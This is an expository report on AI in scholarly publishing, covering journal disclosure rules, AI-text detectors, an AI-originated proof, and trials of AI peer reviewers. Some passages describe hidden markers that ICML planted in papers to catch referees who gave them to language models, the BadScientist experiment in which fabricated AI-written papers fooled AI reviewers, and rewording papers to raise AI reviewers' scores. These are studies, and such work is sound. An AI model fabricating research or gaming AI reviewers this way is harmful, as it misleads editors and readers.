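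Two advisory bodies then spread the rule more widely. The Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises editors on misconduct, stated in February 2023 that an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot take responsibility for the work, declare a conflict of interest or manage a copyright agreement. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, took the same position in May. Both told authors to disclose their use of AI.

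### The rules in 2025 and 2026

*Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) classified the policies of 5,114 leading journals in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use, 27 prohibited it, two allowed it without disclosure and 1,529 had no policy for authors. By October nearly 800 more required disclosure, which would raise the share with a policy from 70 to about 85 per cent.

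Blake (2026), in *AI Content Peer Review Strained as 100+ Publishers Act*, describes a tracker of 50 publisher and society policies from October and November 2026. Of these, 46 ruled out AI authors and 45 required disclosure. Publishers differ more on the details:

| Subject | Usual rule | Particular rules |
|---|---|---|
| AI as author | Not allowed | ICMJE and COPE have ruled it out since 2023 |
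| AI-written text | Allowed if disclosed | Elsevier requires a separate declaration before the references; Springer Nature sorts uses into three levels of risk |
| AI images | No common rule | Elsevier bars AI-generated primary research images |
| Referees' use of AI | No uploading of manuscripts to public AI tools | *Science* bars generative AI in refereeing; PLOS and Wiley allow limited uses, such as translating or editing one's own comments |
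| Penalties | No common rule | COPE made undisclosed use grounds for retraction in August 2025; arXiv suspends authors for a year over unchecked AI output |

Referees have less freedom than authors to use AI. Hoch (2025), head of publication ethics at PLOS, gives two reasons in *The promise and perils of AI use in peer review*. A referee who pastes a manuscript into a public chatbot may breach the author's confidentiality, and AI could help paper mills produce fake referee reports faster. Journals can still run AI tools in-house, where they control what happens to the text.

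The least settled question for authors is whether they must disclose using AI to correct their language. Springer Nature exempted such corrections from disclosure until August 2026, and now recommends disclosing even low-risk language work. An author who had a chatbot rewrite every sentence of a paper in 2025 could therefore have believed, perhaps rightly, that they did not have to disclose it.

### Who can answer for a paper

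The case against AI authors is that they can't be held accountable to readers. Under the ICMJE's criteria, an author must contribute substantially to the work, help to draft or revise it, approve the final version and agree to be accountable for it. A language model can plausibly do the first two. But if a reader later finds an error, nobody can hold the model to a promise to explain it, and no university or funder can discipline it. The Royal Society relied on a similar idea of authorship when it told readers of the *Transactions* that the certainty of the facts rested on the author's credibility, which would mean little unless the author had a reputation to lose.

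Human authors often can't answer for a whole paper either. In 2015 the two largest experiments at CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, published a paper with 5,154 authors on the mass of the Higgs boson. None of them could have checked every component. The ICMJE allows for this, but it expects authors to make sure that somebody investigates any question about the work, and to know which co-author is responsible for which part. Authors can divide accountability this way as long as a person is responsible for every part, so a co-author must have checked any part that a model did.

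Ghostwriting is a more awkward precedent, because it shows that a human byline guarantees little about who shaped a paper. Court documents released in 2009 showed that the drug company Wyeth had paid the firm DesignWrite to draft articles on hormone therapy that academics then signed. The academics were formally accountable, but readers did not know that the drug's maker had shaped the articles. Medical journals expect authors to name any hired writer, and whoever paid for the help, in the acknowledgements. They now treat AI in much the same way, requiring authors to disclose its use and not allowing it to be listed as an author. The comparison supports the ban on AI authors but also shows that the ban achieves little without honest disclosure.

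The argument is weakest when someone signs results that they did not direct and cannot check. Lu, Karanjai and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Publication*, point out that the ICMJE's rule makes people accountable for such results without requiring that they understand them. They distinguish four levels of involvement:

- An *idea-originator* supplies the question and does not claim to have verified how the AI system carried it out.
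- A *co-director* gives the initial direction, evaluates what comes back and steers the work at identifiable points.
- An *endorser* reviews the finished output and accepts responsibility for its quality.
- A *full author* has verified everything.

The Royal Society fellow who "communicated" an outsider's paper was an endorser in this sense. Readers would learn more from these levels than from a signature alone, but an author who had not checked their own paper would have to volunteer that fact.

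A journal can also test authors directly. 机器之心's *AI代写论文露馅？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that editors at *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* asked authors simple questions about their own submissions, and some could not answer. Its examples of such questions are what problem the paper addresses, what a symbol stands for, and which part of the text supports a claim in the abstract. Failure to answer is better evidence of authorship in name only than anything in the prose. The test is also fair to authors who used AI heavily but understand the result. Because authors could get the answers from a chatbot, the test would work best as a live conversation.

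In an essay reposted in Your Democracy's *why reject the best?* (2026), Peter Singer, a philosopher who co-edits the *Journal of Controversial Ideas*, asks what a journal would lose by publishing an excellent AI-written paper whose origins are disclosed. If a person has checked the paper and will answer questions about it, the argument that AI cannot be held accountable justifies leaving the AI off the author list, but not rejecting the paper. Lu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the reader's perspective, because a patient needs to know whether a cancer treatment works, regardless of who or what discovered it. In their view, publication has always certified both that a result holds and that a qualified person contributed enough to claim credit for it, and journals now need to judge these separately.

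*Reviewer Commitment to Authorial Accountability* is a pledge by referees to decline papers whose prose appears to be mostly AI-generated. Its signatories argue that referees assume authors chose each claim deliberately and are ready to defend it, and that machine-written prose gives them less reason to assume this. They accept that prose is an imperfect sign of an author's involvement, and they want journals to find a stronger assurance before sending papers out for review.

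### Seventy-six disclosures

He and Bu also tried to measure whether disclosure rules work. They collected 5,235,012 papers published between January 2021 and June 2025 and used mainly the abstracts to estimate how much of the writing came from AI. Their main method compares how often words appear in a group of papers with how often they appear in known human and AI text, then calculates which mixture of the two best explains the group's word frequencies. They repeated the analysis with three other methods, including the commercial detector ZeroGPT.

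AI writing rose sharply from 2023, fastest in the physical sciences, in journals with a large share of open-access articles, and among authors from non-English-speaking countries. It grew at about the same rate in journals with and without AI policies. Nearly all the policies allowed AI if authors disclosed it, so this growth was not a failure by the journals' own standards.

To measure disclosure, He and Bu searched the full text of 164,579 papers. Of the 75,172 published since 2023, only 76, or about 0.1 per cent, disclosed using AI for writing. The rate rose from 0.01 per cent in early 2023 to 0.43 per cent in the first quarter of 2025. In that quarter, the estimated share of AI writing was about 40 times the disclosure rate, or roughly 17 per cent.

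The gap is too large to be an artefact, but the 40-to-1 ratio does not mean that 39 out of 40 users broke a rule. There are several reasons for caution:

- The method cannot tell polishing from ghostwriting, and some journals exempted polishing.
- The search covered the methods and acknowledgements. Some journals ask for a statement just before the references, in the cover letter or in the submission system, and the search could have missed those.
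- The full-text sample contains too many papers from open-access publishers, which were easier to obtain.
- He and Bu knew which journals had a policy in 2025 but not when each one adopted it. Authors may have submitted many of the papers before any rule applied to them.

The last point also makes it hard to say whether the rules increased disclosure. He and Bu suggest that the gradual rise since 2023 in papers disclosing AI use may mean that policies are encouraging some researchers to be open. Two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with AI policies, but about 70 per cent of all the journals had such policies. If those journals also published about 70 per cent of the sampled papers, authors were no more likely to disclose in journals with a policy than in those without one. A better test would compare disclosure in the same journals before and after they introduced a rule.

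### Why authors keep quiet

Lu and colleagues attribute the low disclosure rate to incentives. An author who discloses AI use risks stigma and uncertain liability for no benefit, while a rival who stays silent avoids both risks. Times Higher Education's *Fear of stigma blamed as 0.1 per cent of papers declare AI* (2026) gives the same explanation. At the American Association for Cancer Research, Evanko's team found AI text in nearly 15 per cent of methods sections in late 2024. Evanko suspected that authors feared rejection even when they had used AI legitimately, according to a news report reposted in *Anyone Seen AI submissions?*. The report adds that many authors are confused about what they must disclose.

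A rough calculation shows how strong the incentive to hide AI use could be. Suppose a published paper is worth $5,000 to its author and disclosure lowers the chance of acceptance by two percentage points. Disclosure then costs the author $100 on average. If a journal punishes one undisclosed case in 1,000, the penalty would have to cost the author more than $100,000 to make disclosure the better choice financially. Most people do not decide such things by arithmetic alone, but a journal that wants disclosure can either reduce what authors lose by disclosing or catch more of those who do not disclose.

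He and Bu describe authors who don't disclose AI use as cautious, given how unsettled the norms are. Alex Glynn, who collects examples of undisclosed AI text in published papers, told The Scientist, "I would describe it as a lie." Glynn wants publishers to drop vague exemptions such as "light editing" and to retract papers promptly when the misuse is clear. Each description probably fits some authors. Removing the exemptions would make the two groups easier to tell apart, because an author could no longer claim confusion about where editing ends.

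### Detectors

Early detectors of AI text were too inaccurate for enforcing any rule. Lu and colleagues cite a test of OpenAI's detector from 2023, which identified 26 per cent of AI texts and wrongly flagged 9 per cent of human ones. If 200 of 1,000 papers were AI-written, the detector would flag 52 of them and 72 human-written papers, so most of the accusations would be false.

Pangram, the detector that *Organization Science* used, is far more accurate. At the error rates in the independent test of 2025, it would catch at least 192 of the same 200 papers and wrongly flag fewer than one of the other 800. A large archive could still have many papers wrongly flagged. If arXiv had run Pangram on its 40,363 submissions in September 2026, and people had written 80 per cent of them, Pangram could have wrongly flagged up to about 32 that month.

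Error rates also vary with the kind of text. Blake says that commercial detectors often mistake human writing for AI, particularly the formal prose of non-native English speakers. This fairly describes many older tools, but the 2025 test suggests that it doesn't apply to all current ones. The US Office of Research Integrity advised in August 2026 that a detector's result should not be the only basis for a finding of misconduct, though it can be a reason to start an inquiry.

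The larger problem is that even an accurate detector analyzes only the prose and can't establish who did the thinking. Most journals allow AI text, so a correct result proves nothing until an editor compares it with the author's disclosure.

### Editors who would not act

In *Editors Should Reject Bad AI-Written Academic Articles Because They’re Bad*, Kevin Munger (2026), a political scientist and journal editor, describes three requests from reputable journals over two months to review papers that seemed largely or substantially AI-generated. All three journals required a disclosure statement, but each paper's statement was missing or incomplete. Munger told the editors, who said that the review could mention the concern but would not act on it themselves. Some said that the company that owned the journal had ruled out formal enforcement.

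This is one referee's account, and Munger identified the AI prose mainly by eye. But other referees have had similar disputes. In July a professor told the philosophy news site Daily Nous about a disagreement over a suspected AI submission and asked how often this happened to others (*If You Think You’re Refereeing an AI-Written Submission, What Should You Do?*, 2026). One reader suggested recommending rejection without comments, so the author could not feed them back into the model.

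Munger thinks that a rule nobody enforces is worse than an unclear one, because honest authors follow it and lose ground to those who don't. Publishers may avoid enforcement because they fear making a false accusation. Munger would accept running every paper through the AI-text detector Pangram, but would rather have editors desk-reject papers for bad writing, which requires no accusation. Munger estimates that a full round of refereeing takes about 20 times as long as a desk rejection.

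Editors at *Organization Science* already seem to screen papers by the quality of their prose, since they desk-rejected most AI-written papers. This works only while machine prose is recognisably bad. It does not catch a well-written paper whose authors hide that AI wrote it, and it may penalise people who do good research but write poor English. A special issue that Munger is editing assumes that authors use AI at every stage, and requires them to verify the output and make sure it is good.

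### Credit for a machine's idea

On 23 November 2026, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a paper with an unusually candid disclosure. The paper solves a well-known problem in computer science. In a network whose links each have a weight, a minimum spanning tree connects every point using links with the lowest possible total weight. Researchers had long wanted a method that makes no random choices and whose running time grows only in proportion to the number of links, *m*.

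Bosagh Zadeh (2026), in *Lowerbound for Minimum Spanning Tree*, describes how close earlier work had come. In 1995 Karger, Klein and Tarjan found a method that relies on random choices and whose average running time grows in proportion to the number of links, *m*. In 2000 Chazelle removed the randomness but added a very slowly growing factor to the running time. Two years later Pettie and Ramachandran gave a method that was as fast as possible, although nobody knew how fast that was. Its running time depends on how many times any method must compare two links. Khanna, Putterman and Song proved that this number grows in proportion to *m*, which settled how fast the method is.

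Three authors wrote that the main ideas behind a proof were "entirely generated by AI", specifically OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, "with minimal human intellectual intervention". The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported the statement in a November 2026 blog post, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The three described their part as verifying, simplifying and clarifying the proof.

Other recent papers on related problems disclose AI help but are less clear about who had the ideas, so readers cannot separate the AI's contribution from the authors'. Bosagh Zadeh acknowledges in one sentence that OpenAI's ChatGPT and Codex helped to develop the arguments, prepare the arithmetic checks and draft the text. *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) credits two models with assisting in "some proofs". *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces*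 (2026) says that its authors developed the ideas behind two main theorems through discussions with a model.

Some disclosures give more detail. *Space-Optimal Spanning Tree Algorithms in Bounded-Deletion Streams* (2026) names three models and the sections and appendices each one worked on. *Finding and Certifying Weighted Minimum Cuts with Cut Queries* (2026) describes the work in order. Its author had already proved a bound for one kind of network and gave that proof to GPT-6 Astra, which returned a proof for networks in general. Another result started from a conversation with a colleague, and the author asked the model to try the approach they had discussed. The account takes only a few paragraphs and credits both the colleague and the model.

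These few papers come from one field, so they are weak evidence of how often authors disclose AI use. Aaronson says such use of AI has become standard in theoretical computer science, which may be why researchers there feel free to admit it. Readers can also check a proof themselves, but they have to trust that a biology experiment took place.

The spanning-tree paper passes the accountability test because its authors verified the proof and can answer questions about it. Lu and colleagues treat the originating idea as the human contribution that current AI systems cannot replicate, but here the model supplied the ideas. Under the usual rules, only the people can be authors, even though they are accountable for ideas they did not originate.

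The distinction is even less clear in later papers. Bosagh Zadeh, who adapts part of the new method, writes that Khanna, Putterman and Song "proved" the result, and lists it under their names in a table of the problem's history. This is normal citation practice, and accurate in that they published a proof and vouched for it. They seem to have lost little formal credit by disclosing AI's role, at least in the first days. However, anyone who reads only the citations will not learn that a machine had the main ideas. Researchers with less remarkable results can't count on the same treatment, since an editor may be more willing to forgive AI's role in a famous result than in a routine one.

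Physicists have argued more sharply over a paper by Stephen Hsu. A commenter on *Theoretical Physics Slop*, a post on Peter Woit's blog, complained that Hsu's acknowledgements mentioned only peripheral uses of AI, while a separate paper explained the AI's larger role. Woit noted that some people thought Hsu should have made the model a co-author. Under the ICMJE and COPE rules, the remedy would be a fuller statement in the main paper, where readers of the result would see it.

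### The university presses' charter

In November 2026, seven university presses launched a University Press Charter that puts human judgment at the centre of their use of AI. Cambridge and Bristol led the group, which also included Edinburgh, Liverpool, London, Manchester and Princeton. Albanese (2026), in *Facing Uncertainty, University Press 'Charter' Calls for a Commitment to Scholarly Publishing*, traces the charter to discussions in Britain and North America that summer. The founders' announcement, *University Presses Unite as AI and Financial Pressures Threaten Scholarly Publishing* (Society for Scholarly Publishing, 2026), listed 108 signatories in 26 countries. AUPresses (2026), the association that hosts the charter, reported 138 in 31 countries.

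The presses that signed the charter promise to put quality and integrity above volume, be more open about what publishing costs, widen access and support fair recognition for work such as peer review. They also commit to "developing responsible approaches" to AI. Mandy Hill, managing director of Cambridge University Press, said that papers now appear faster while some publishers neglect rigorous review, so people trust the content less.

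The promise about volume is the most substantial, because charging per paper rewards publishing more papers, as it did at Hindawi. University presses generally reinvest their surpluses in publishing and the wider academic mission, so they may find it easier to turn papers away than a company with shareholders. They still have costs to cover, and several also charge for open-access publication.

The commitments on AI are much looser than the disclosure rules many journals already have. The biochemistry editors' ban of 1966 was a single rule that each journal could enforce by refusing a paper. The charter instead invites presses to show what steps they have taken, and its British supporters plan talks with funders, universities and policymakers. A press could give the commitments some force by telling its editors that they may reject a paper over a false disclosure. Some of the editors Munger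 wrote to said they lacked that permission.

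## AI reviewers on trial, 2023 to 2026

Referees, like authors, used AI without disclosing it. The best-known count comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), which posts its referees' reports online. In November 2025 Graham Neubig, an AI researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, received wordy reviews that were full of bullet points and asked for odd statistical analyses. *Major AI conference flooded with peer reviews written fully by AI* (2025), a repost of a *Nature* article, reports that Neubig offered a reward to anyone who would scan all the conference's papers and reviews for AI text. Max Spero, who runs the company behind the Pangram detector, answered the next day.

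Pangram labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews, or 21 per cent, as fully AI-generated. Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026) checked these labels before using them in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*. At the false-alarm rate that economists measured in 2025, the detector would have wrongly flagged at most about 60 human reviews, too few to change the estimate. The label's meaning is less certain. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) cites a test on 50,156 reviews in which five detectors often classified human-written reviews as machine-written when a model had only polished them. Some of the 15,899 reviews may therefore contain a referee's own judgments in a model's words.

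ICLR allowed referees to use a language model if they disclosed it and took responsibility for the result. On 19 November ICLR (2025) announced that referees who posted very poor reviews, with false claims or invented references, could have their own submissions rejected. It then ran two detectors on every review and told area chairs which reviews both had flagged as entirely AI-generated. In its retrospective, ICLR says it treated a detector flag as one possible sign of a bad review, much like unusual brevity. It will drop referees whom area chairs repeatedly flagged for low quality.

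Other counts suggest that ICLR was not unusual. Kim, Deng and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that language models had substantially modified between 6.5 and 16.9 per cent of the review text at several computer science conferences. At the journal *Organization Science*, nearly 40 per cent of reviews now contain some AI text, according to Scalene, a newsletter about peer review.

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) tried stricter rules in 2026. Some referees agreed not to use AI, and the conference hid markers in their copies of the papers that could reveal whether they had given the files to a language model. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that ICML rejected 497 papers by 398 referees who broke this promise. The markers flagged about 1.5 per cent of the reviews written under the ban, but in a later anonymous survey,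 22.5 per cent of referees under the ban admitted using AI. The true rate may be higher, because the survey was voluntary and left out the people ICML had caught.

### Four ways to measure an AI reviewer

Conferences could not keep AI out of refereeing, so several began testing it openly. Their trials used four measures, and a good result on one does not imply a good result on another.

| Measure | What it can show | Validity or importance of the research |
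|---|---|---|
| User satisfaction | Whether authors, referees or editors like the reviews | Neither directly, since a review can please people and be wrong |
| Agreement with human scores | Whether AI would have ranked papers as people did | A mixture, since human scores combine the two |
| Errors found | Whether AI notices faults in a paper | Mainly validity |
| Effect on decisions | Whether a conference accepts different papers | Neither directly, since a changed decision may be better or worse |

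### One labelled review for every paper

AAAI-26, whose committee had roughly tripled in a year, ran the first conference-wide trial of official AI reviews in autumn 2025. Every paper that reached full review received one clearly labelled AI review alongside at least two human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system produced all 22,977 reviews in less than a day, for under $1 each. OpenAI, a conference sponsor, donated the use of its models.

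The system converted each paper into text that preserved equations and tables, then looked for faults in five stages: story (the problem and the claimed contribution), presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. In the evaluation and correctness stages it could run code to test calculations, and in the significance stage it could search for earlier publications. It drafted a review from the results, checked the draft for unsupported claims and revised it. Another program screened the finished reviews for problems, and people inspected what it flagged.

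The AI gave no score, recommendation or estimate of a paper's chances. AAAI's *Overview of the AI Review System* states that people made all decisions and that senior committee members had to remove any harmful content. Authors could reply to the AI review. The system did not respond, but the human referees could read the reply. The Royal Society had a similar arrangement in the nineteenth century, when a referee reported in writing and a committee voted.

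Biswas and colleagues invited authors and committee members to rate individual reviews on a scale from −2 to 2. AI reviews scored higher than human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest differences were in identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). Respondents also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain technical errors. Overall, 53.9 per cent found the AI reviews useful and 20.2 per cent did not.

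These are opinions from people who chose to answer and knew which reviews came from AI. Of the 5,834 responses, 2,009 concerned AI reviews, so at least nine in ten AI reviews received no rating. Authors were more enthusiastic than committee members, 49.4 per cent of whom agreed that the AI had overlooked something a human referee would probably have caught.

The most common complaint in the written comments was that the AI judged novelty, significance and impact poorly. This would matter less at a journal that reviews only for soundness.

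Only 13.8 per cent of committee members said that the AI review had changed their view of a paper. Every paper had an AI review, so the conference had no comparison group for measuring how many decisions the reviews changed.

### Finding planted errors and real ones

The AAAI team tested error detection directly by using a language model to plant 783 faults, one at a time, in papers from the previous year's conference. They then compared the full system with a single prompt asking a model for a review.

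| Type of planted fault | Single request | Full AAAI-26 system |
|---|---|---|
| Story | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Evaluations | 52% | 75% |
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Significance | 26% | 45% |
| All faults | 43% | 64% |

The results fit the complaints in the survey, since the system did best on correctness and worst on significance. But another model judged whether each review had found the fault. The test also did not penalise false alarms, so a system that raised every conceivable objection would score very well, even though a referee would have to read them all.

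Google researchers tried to reduce false alarms, among other problems, with the Paper Assistant Tool, which checks papers in mathematics and computer science. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) explain why running a model repeatedly is a poor solution. Suppose each run produces ten objections and has a 10 per cent chance of finding a critical error. Ten runs produce about 100 objections and find the error once on average. If the runs are independent, there is still a 35 per cent chance they all miss it.

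Google's tool instead divides the paper into sections and gives the hardest ones the most computing time. Separate model runs examine each section with access to the whole paper. A final run combines the reports, removes duplicates and uses a web search to check them for invented papers or theorems.

The researchers tested the tool on 26 papers with 29 known mistakes in equations or proofs, which had led to corrections or retractions. It found 26 of the mistakes, or 89.7 per cent. The underlying model found 16, or 55.2 per cent, when asked once. In one paper about Banach spaces, a topic in mathematical analysis, the model missed a false claim when asked once, while the tool constructed a counterexample that invalidated the main theorem.

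These were real errors that people had made and usually missed, which makes the test more realistic than one with planted errors. But the test is small, and because all the papers were known to be wrong, it cannot measure how often the tool would flag a correct proof as wrong. The corrections were also public, so some of them may have been in the model's training data.

Human referees can do badly on similar tests. Kim, Deng and colleagues describe an experiment at a machine-learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews mentioned a planted flaw. At the detection rate in the *BMJ* trial, three independent referees would together catch about two-thirds of major errors, close to the AAAI system's 64 per cent. The papers and errors were different, so the comparison is only illustrative, but it suggests that AI reviewers already catch major errors roughly as well as a small human panel.

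### Checking papers before submission

Google first offered its tool to authors, who received one report before the deadline and could keep it private. They used it on about 4,500 papers before ICML 2026, and on others before STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science.

| Authors' answers | STOC (124 responses) | ICML (733 responses) |
|---|---|---|
| Would use the tool again | 97% | 92.1% |
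| Feedback mostly or entirely factual | 55.8% | 64.8% |
| Found a gap in the theory that took over an hour to fix | 11.6% | 35.4% |
| Ran new experiments as a result | not given | 31% |

The ICML figure for gaps in theory covers only papers that contained theory, according to the conference's own account, *Retrospective on PAT x ICML 2026 AI Paper Assistant Program*. Google's paper reports that 90.7 per cent of ICML respondents found the feedback very or mostly helpful, but the conference's account puts satisfaction at 73.3 per cent of 869 responses.

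Authors liked the tool even though fewer than two-thirds of those at ICML called its feedback mostly factual. This makes sense because authors know their papers well and can quickly dismiss false objections. Referees and area chairs would need longer, so a tool that works well for authors could still mislead them. Checking before submission also saves referees' time, as vouching by fellows once did at the Royal Society. But Jayaram and colleagues warn that removing obvious mistakes can make weak papers harder to tell from good ones.

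### Human and AI reports compared

Other researchers asked experts to rate human and AI reviews of the same papers. Livaudais and Iourovitski presented one such study, *AI-Augmented Peer Review, Collaboration Dynamics, and Human Reviewer Performance*, at the Peer Review Congress. In 2024 they recruited 133 people to review 100 manuscripts in physics, mathematics and machine learning or to rate the reviews from zero to five.

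| Reviewer | Working alone | Combined with a human |
|---|---|---|
| Symby, a tool for scientific evaluation | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-4 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 3.4 | 3.5 |
| Human | 3.3 | |

Mixed reviews did best with each tool. But the two researchers work for the company that makes Symby, which ranked first, and the models are now several generations old. Raters who knew that AI might be involved gave lower scores, averaging 3.0 compared with 3.7 for those who did not know. That difference was larger than most of the differences between reviewers.

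Alahdab, Franco and colleagues reported early results from the *BMJ* at the same congress, in *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*. An editor rated how well reviews identified strengths and weaknesses, giving AI reviews an average of 4.12 out of 5 and human reviews 2.70. These results cover only five submissions, but the full study will include 200.

The strongest results for AI come from two Harvard researchers, King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. They used 134 human reviews of 124 papers from a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on drafts before submission. Former journal editors told them these reviews were among the best they had seen. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 compared the human and AI reviews blind.

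In *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* (Turner, 2026), GPT-5.5 preferred the AI review every time. Models may favour text written by other models, so King and Worthington also asked three former editors, who chose the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. The AI reviews made incorrect claims at about a third of the human rate and cited no invented sources. They kept their advantage when the researchers compared reviews of similar length. This check mattered because evaluators in a NeurIPS 2022 experiment preferred reviews that researchers had padded with useless text.

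The editors judged only ten pairs of reviews, so the evidence from human judges is limited. King also directs the institute that developed the service. The main limitation is that the service asks referees to help authors improve a draft, not to decide whether a journal should publish it. Turner concludes that AI can do more of the work of improving drafts, but that an accountable person should still judge what a field ought to read. Results at journals have been mixed. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) mentions a study of 119 manuscripts at *BMJ Open* in which human referees raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In another study, of 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors rated AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

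A larger study, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), checked individual criticisms instead of whole reviews. Forty-five scientists spent 469 hours on 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. They judged whether each criticism was correct, then whether it was significant, then whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. On a measure combining all three, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 per cent, against 48.2 per cent for the best-rated human referee of each paper.

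GPT-5.2 and the other two models made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated referee, but their correct ones were more often important and well supported. The researchers' limit of five criticisms per AI review may have helped the models. AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms, while human reviews averaged 8.8 and so had more room for minor points. Experts also identified 16 recurring weaknesses in the AI reviews, including a poor grasp of the methods accepted in particular subfields.

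### Agreement with human scores

AI reviewers do worse at scoring papers. In the experiments of Baumann and colleagues, AI and human scores had a correlation of only 0.15, where 1 means perfect agreement. Two models gave average scores of 7.3 and 6.1 out of ten, while human referees gave an average of 4.3. Results vary greatly between models. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), one model's scores on 50 ICLR papers had a correlation of 0.62 with human scores, while another's had almost none.

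Newer models also disagree about how many papers are good enough to accept. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared six AI reviewers on the same 150 papers. The most generous rated 99 per cent of them at least a "weak accept" and the strictest only 7 per cent, while ICLR had accepted 27.4 per cent of its submissions. Correlations between pairs of models' rankings ranged from 0.15 to 0.66. If a conference relied on AI scores, its choice of model would therefore determine whether many papers were accepted.

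A single model is fairly consistent with itself. In *PaperScorer* (2026), repeated runs on the same papers gave the same accept-or-reject decision 89.4 per cent of the time, while the two human committees at NeurIPS 2021 agreed on 77 per cent of papers. But as Cortes and Lawrence warned about human committees, a reviewer can be consistent without judging papers well.

Baumann and colleagues also compared how well human and AI scores predict ICLR's decisions. Given a random pair of one accepted and one rejected paper, the average human score ranks the accepted paper higher about 82 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent for the average AI score and 50 per cent for guessing. Area chairs used the human scores to make the decisions, so this is weaker evidence for human judgment than it looks. The decisions are also inconsistent. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites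 an estimate that a paper accepted in 2020 had a 66 per cent chance of being accepted again if reviewed again.

Clanuwat (2026) argues in *Beyond Imitation* that AI reviewers should be tested on finding errors, not on imitating human reviews. This is clearly the better test for validity, since a planted contradiction is an error whether or not human referees noticed it. It doesn't help with importance, because there is no agreed answer to compare against.

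### Fabricated and reworded papers

AI reviewers can also approve research that never took place. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment called BadScientist, in which AI systems wrote papers reporting invented experiments. AI reviewers accepted up to 82 per cent of them. Some reviewers raised concerns about integrity but still scored the paper high enough for acceptance. This suggests that a conference should not rely on an AI reviewer's score, even when its written comments are good.

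The 82 per cent is the highest rate in a test designed to fool the reviewers, so it isn't a typical failure rate. Human referees also struggle to detect invented data, since they normally see only the author's account of an experiment. But AI makes such papers easy to produce, and if an AI reviewer approves them, they may face no other check.

Rewording alone can also raise the scores that AI reviewers give. Baumann and colleagues had models rewrite 60 ICLR papers without adding experiments, and had AI reviewers score both versions. Scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of models and instructions. Most changes were stylistic, but some rewrites added interpretations that the results did not support. It would be useful to know how much the same changes would sway human referees.

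This weakness complicates one of King and Worthington's proposals, in which a journal would publish an official prompt and authors would use it to generate an AI review to submit with their paper. Authors could revise until the review was favourable, whether or not the research had improved. The editor would also see a second AI review, generated from a private prompt. This would help, but a change in style that earns a better review from one model may also earn one from another.

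Liu and colleagues use a simple model to show how superficial papers and superficial reviews could sustain each other. Authors choose between exploratory research and work designed mainly to get accepted, while referees choose between careful and superficial assessment. Let *x* be the share of authors who write for acceptance and *y* the share of reviews that are superficial. The extra benefit of the easier choice is:

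- for an author: α + β*y*
- for a referee: γ + κ*x*

Suppose that α = −2, β = 5, γ = −3 and κ = 5. Authors then do better by writing for acceptance once more than 40 per cent of reviews are superficial, and reviewers do better by reviewing superficially once more than 60 per cent of authors write for acceptance. If both shares start below these thresholds, they fall towards zero. If both start above them, they rise until nobody does exploratory research or careful reviewing, even though everyone might prefer the other outcome. A temporary programme of audits could have a lasting effect if it pushed both shares back below the thresholds. The parameter values are invented, and nobody has measured whether any real conference is above or below its thresholds.

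### Reviews that resemble one another

A conference asks several referees to read a paper because each may notice something different. In the study of *Nature* papers, Kim, Yoon and colleagues found that criticisms from two AI reviewers overlapped 21 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for two human referees. Of the AI reviewers' criticisms, 26 per cent had no human counterpart. An AI review therefore adds more to a panel of people than to a panel of other AI reviewers.

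Baumann and colleagues found the same pattern in the wording of reviews. They measured similarity with a program that converts each text into a list of numbers and compares the lists, with 1 meaning identical. Human reviews of the same ICLR paper had an average similarity of 0.811, and AI reviews 0.882. Models also reused stock questions. One phrase appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7 per cent of the papers, while the most common phrase in ICLR's own reviews appeared in fewer than 1 per cent. The difference in similarity was much smaller among the reviews that referees posted at ICLR 2026, where fully AI-generated reviews of different papers had a similarity of 0.486 and all other reviews 0.467.

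AI reviewers' scores agreed with one another about as closely as human referees' scores do. The correlation between AI reviewers' scores was 0.49, and Cortes and Lawrence's figures for NeurIPS 2014 imply about 0.50 between two human referees, once differences in harshness are removed. The overlap in criticisms is better evidence that AI reviewers are too alike, which matters because three referees who all notice the same errors catch no more than one would alone.

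### Two conditions for automation

Based on these results, Baumann and colleagues argue that today's AI systems should not write paper reviews. They say any automated system must preserve the variety of expert opinion and prevent authors from easily raising their scores without improving the science. Even then, a conference would have to settle who is accountable when a review is wrong.

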